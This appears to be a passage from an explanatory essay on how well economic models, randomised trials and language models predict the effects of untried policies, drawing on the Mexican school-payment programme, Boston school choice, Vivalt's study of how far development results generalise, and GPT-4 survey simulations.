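The model predicted boys' attendance rates better than it predicted the programme's effect on them. It predicted about the same gain for boys as for girls, while the gain in the experiment was smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero. The predicted attendance rate was still right because the model tended to underestimate attendance without payments by a few percentage points, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The model also overestimated attendance under the programme among children who had finished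 primary school but were behind for their age, by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the sample was too small to measure the experimental effect on them precisely.

Todd and Wolpin deliberately left the paid families out when they fitted the model. A researcher who can see all the data can keep adjusting a model until it fits, which makes a good fit weak evidence. Schorfheide and Wolpin, in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, note that holding out data is appealing but has little basis in standard statistical theory, which favours using all the data. They justify the practice by modellers' temptation to make such adjustments. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe Schorfheide and Wolpin's example, in which a policymaker does best by withholding half of the sample from the modellers.

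A model that passes such a test can be used to evaluate designs that the experiment did not include. Nearly all children in grades 3 to 5 attended school anyway, so paying for those grades had little effect on attendance. Todd and Wolpin calculated that for about the same cost, the government could drop those payments and raise the ones for grades 6 to 9 by about 45%. They predicted that this would increase the share of girls who finish ninth grade by 3.4 percentage points and the share of boys by 3.8. A team led by Orazio Attanasio used a quite different model of the same programme and also predicted a large gain from a similar change.

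These predictions deserve less trust than the one for girls' attendance. The model predicts that, without the programme, 19.8% of girls and 22.8% of boys finish ninth grade. Among children from eligible families who were already 16 to 20 years old in 1997, about 31% of both girls and boys had done so. The model therefore substantially underpredicts the outcome that the redesigned payments are supposed to improve, even without a change in policy.

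### Marschak's maxim

Todd and Wolpin modelled births, schooling and work over a couple's whole married life, but their question about payments may not have required such a full model. In 1953, the economist Jacob Marschak observed that researchers can answer many policy questions without estimating every part of a structural model. They need only some combination of its parameters, provided that combination stays the same under the new policy. James Heckman later called this Marschak's maxim. Attanasio (2018) similarly notes in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* that estimating one component of a model is sometimes enough.

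Todd and Wolpin (2023) give the example of a government with no welfare programme that wants to know how many single mothers would stop working if it paid a benefit to those who don't work. Suppose a mother can earn 300 a week and has 100 a week from other sources, and the proposed benefit is 80. She would have 400 if she worked and 180 if she did not.

Some mothers already face exactly that choice without any programme. A mother with a wage of 220 and other income of 180 has 400 if she works and 180 if she does not. In general, a benefit of b changes a mother's budget in the same way as raising her other income by b and lowering her wage by b. The government can therefore look up what mothers in that position do now. The percentages below are invented.

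| Proposed benefit | Mothers to look up | Share who work now | Predicted change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | wage 300, other income 100 | 70% | |
| 80 | wage 220, other income 180 | 58% | −12 points |
| 120 | wage 180, other income 220 | 50% | −20 points |

The forecaster only needs the relation between mothers' two possible incomes and the share who work, not how much mothers value money or free time, or why. The forecaster can use the same records to predict the effect of every size of benefit. The Mexican payments have a similar structure, because a family gets the child's wage if the child works and the payment if the child studies.

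The method depends on several assumptions, and the records are not enough to check all of them. Mothers with low wages must not differ from the others in how much they like working, or the table will mix the effect of wages with the effect of tastes. The records must include mothers with the required combinations of wage and other income. Employers must not raise wages when some of their staff leave. Some mothers may also refuse welfare because they find it shameful, in which case the method would predict too large a drop in employment. Researchers can't detect this in data from before the programme, when there was no benefit to refuse.

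To decide whether the benefit is worth more to mothers than it costs taxpayers, the government would need a fuller model that includes how mothers value free time, which the table does not show. Lucas recommended modelling preferences, constraints and expectations in full. Under Marschak's maxim, a forecaster can model less when the policy changes only things that have already varied for other reasons.

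### School choice in Boston

Forecasters can also predict people's choices correctly and still mispredict the result. In Boston, families rank the public schools they want, and a computer assigns places using these lists, priorities and a lottery. In 2013, the city decided to change which schools each family could list. Pathak and Shi forecast the effects for the city and published their predictions before families made their choices in January 2014 (*How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, 2018). For a typical applicant to the lower of the two kindergarten grades, the reform removed sixteen choices, added three and kept nine.

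The researchers fitted two versions of McFadden's kind of model to past choices, using variables such as walking distance and test scores. They compared these with a simple rule that needed no estimation and was similar to one the city had used. Under the rule, children stay in their current programme if they have one, and otherwise choose a school that a sibling attends, then the schools with the best test results, and then the nearest. For each of 14 neighbourhoods, they predicted children's chances of getting into a better school, how far they would travel, and how many would get no place.

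The choice models were more accurate than the rule for the lower grade, but the rule was slightly more accurate for the upper grade on two of the three outcomes. Pathak and Shi traced the problem to their forecast of who would apply, which they had based on recent trends and averages. Applications from new families fell after years of growth. More children than expected continued from the lower grade, partly because the researchers had misunderstood how the city handled these children. A separate office also changed the language test that decided which children were eligible for certain programmes.

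When Pathak and Shi repeated their predictions with the actual applicants, the choice models were more accurate than the rule in both grades. Refitting the models to the choices families made after the reform improved the predictions very little, so preferences had stayed much the same even though the lists of schools had changed greatly. The rule had done well in the upper grade because its errors about choices offset the errors about applicants.

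The errors could have affected the decision. Pathak and Shi compared the plans that Boston had considered, using the model fitted to the new choices and applicants as the reference. Using the old choices instead reversed 5% of the comparisons between plans, and using the old applicants as well reversed 16%. The simple rule reversed nearly a third. The structural part of the forecast was reliable, but it depended on an ordinary projection of trends, which failed.

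Few studies have checked predictions of an untried policy's effects against what happened. Pathak and Shi say theirs was, to their knowledge, the first since work on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, to publish a choice model's predictions before a reform and check them afterwards. They cite a study of airline mergers in which simulations did not accurately predict ticket prices. Todd and Wolpin describe a study of a company's pension bonus in which a structural model was better than a simpler statistical model at forecasting how many employees would leave. Studies whose predictions failed may have been less likely to be published, and it's difficult to estimate a success rate from so few.

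### Carrying a trial's result elsewhere

A randomised trial avoids most of these modelling assumptions, because it can measure an effect without explaining how it comes about. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025) that an effect without a mechanism is rarely useful, partly because people almost always want to apply it to someone outside the trial. A reader in academic medicine replied with the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Doctors raise the dose or add a second drug depending on how far a patient's cholesterol has fallen. If the trials had recorded only deaths and heart attacks, doctors would know that the drugs work on average but would have much less to guide them with a particular patient.

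Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) gives an example from nutrition. In 1980, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a programme that weighed young children regularly, gave extra food to those who were growing too slowly, and taught mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition fell, and evaluators attributed much of the decline to the programme. Bangladesh started a similar programme in the 1990s, but evaluators found little effect on malnutrition.

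Cartwright and Hardie attribute the difference to who controlled the food. In rural Bangladesh, men usually did the shopping, and a mother who lived with her husband's family often had to let her mother-in-law distribute the food. The programme taught mothers, who often did not make these decisions. Some families also used the extra food to replace a meal or gave it to other relatives.

On this account, the same principle may have held in both places, namely that children eat better if the person in charge of their food learns what they need. In Tamil Nadu that person was usually the mother. Adjusting the Indian results for age or income with the transport formula would not have revealed the problem, because neither variable captures who controls the food. A survey of a few hundred households might have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to ask who did. Cartwright and Hardie had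 the advantage of looking for an explanation after the programme had disappointed.

### How far results vary

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations*, Vivalt (2019) collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, 474 of them randomised trials. She calculated how often the available results would correctly predict whether a similar study would find a positive or a negative effect. The median across combinations of programme and outcome was 67%. According to Collins, in *Generalisability*, the figure in Vivalt's 2020 article is 61%.

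Both figures are low, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Suppose a programme helps in 80% of places and does harm in the rest. Someone who sees one result and predicts the same direction for the next place will be right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The size of an effect was even harder to predict than its direction. The typical error in Vivalt's study was about twice the average effect.

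The direction of the effect was predictable at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, payments like Mexico's on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most effects of small loans and financial training, predictions of the direction were only slightly better than a coin flip. A bed net stops mosquitoes in any country, and the payments reward the same behaviour that the researchers measure. A small loan raises a family's income only if the borrower has a good use for the money, finds customers and can repay. It is reasonable to expect effects that depend on fewer local conditions to carry over better, but Vivalt's data show only which results were consistent, not why.

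Vivalt found that study characteristics explained little of the variation. Sampling error accounted for only about 9% of it. Government programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after she controlled for study size. Geography made little or no difference in her data. In an online discussion, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, she doubted that a focus on mechanisms would solve the problem completely, because details of implementation also matter.

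An experiment in Kenya supports her point about implementation. Researchers randomly assigned some schools to receive an extra teacher on a short contract. Pupils' test scores rose where a charity ran the scheme but not where the government did, although the country, the period and the type of teacher were the same.

### The extrapolator's circle

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel described a logical difficulty with such predictions, which he called the extrapolator's circle. A researcher can apply a result from Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh only if the two places are alike in the ways that matter. But to establish that, it seems the researcher must already know how the programme works in Bangladesh, in which case the result from Tamil Nadu is no longer needed.

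He thought one could escape it by comparing only selected stages of a mechanism. His example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on stored nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant. Feeding it to people to find out which animal they resemble would be unethical. The liver first converts aflatoxin into a reactive compound that damages DNA, and an enzyme can then neutralise the compound. Mice have a very effective form of this enzyme. Tests on human tissue showed that people neutralise the compound much less well, so the rat is the better guide.

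The comparison works because the researchers already knew the stages and could examine the critical one without observing any cancers. They did not have to compare every earlier stage, because a difference there matters only if it changes a later one. Similarly, nobody would need to run a nutrition programme to ask Bangladeshi families who serves the food.

Steel's method is only as reliable as its list of stages. Biologists can often test such a list in the laboratory. In Kenya, anyone who described the mechanism as "an extra teacher gives pupils more attention" would have found no difference between the two versions of the scheme, because the relevant difference was who ran it. Comparing stages is also better for predicting whether an effect will occur than how large it will be.

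### Models that transfer and models that do not

With enough past cases, a forecaster can measure how well predictions usually carry over from one place to another, without knowing in advance which places are alike. Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022). They used 44 data sets in which people stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a gamble. They fitted models to some sets and tested them on others.

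The economic models have only a few parameters, such as one for how strongly people dislike risk. They were compared with flexible machine-learning methods, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The machine-learning methods predicted better when the test cases came from the same data set as the training cases, but the economic models predicted better when the test cases came from a different one.

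For example, suppose people value a prize of x dollars at x^0.8. They will then value a 50% chance of $100 at about $42, because 42^0.8 is half of 100^0.8, and a 50% chance of $1,000 at about $420. A standard random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data. If it has seen only prizes of up to $100, it can't predict more than the highest valuation in those data, which would be at most about $100.

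The economic models did better even though they don't describe the mechanism behind people's choices. The formula x^0.8 summarises behaviour without representing what happens in the brain. It transferred better to new gambles because it allows only a few patterns, which fit gambles of many sizes. The gambles were also a narrow test, since no policy changed and people had no reason to adapt their behaviour.

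### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Language models have made it possible to use a much wider range of past cases. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, which had 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment of this kind, some people read a message, others don't, and both groups answer the same question. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, which was at least as good as people's forecasts.

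The published results may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when its training ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90, so memorisation can't explain the result. It is also evidence about interventions, because each effect came from a randomised experiment.

Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If the true effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effects. A forecaster can correct for this by shrinking the predictions, but that requires known results from similar experiments. GPT-4's predictions were also much less accurate for nine very large studies that each compared many treatments, some of them in everyday settings instead of surveys.

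Predicting individuals is harder than predicting averages. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models each supplied with one person's earlier survey answers. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented averaged only about 0.2.

In another 2025 paper, *General Social Agents*, Benjamin Manning and John Horton gave language models instructions based on theories of how people reason in games, then adjusted the instructions using human choices in a few games. They used the models to predict how people would first play 1,500 new games drawn at random from a set of 883,320. On average, the predictions were better than those of standard game theory, an established psychological model, and the same language models without the instructions. In this case, theory and a little relevant data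 improved on what the language models had learned from their general training data.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, warn against testing policies with a language-model simulation merely because the simulation reproduces a familiar pattern. They argue that models without the relevant causal structure cannot be used to test counterfactual scenarios. This is too strong as a general rule, since Hewitt and colleagues' model predicted the effects of unseen experiments without any stated mechanism. Zhao and colleagues accept that checking predictions against outcomes may be enough where possible. Their objection is stronger for new kinds of intervention, which have no comparable results to check predictions against.

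Most of the survey experiments lasted minutes and measured opinions or intentions. A government considering a new tax needs to know what people will do over several years, after they have learned to avoid it and employers have adjusted wages. The Mexican experiment measured attendance after one year, and Todd and Wolpin had to rely on their model for longer-term effects. Testing a language model's forecasts of long-term effects would require long trials, which are expensive and therefore rare.
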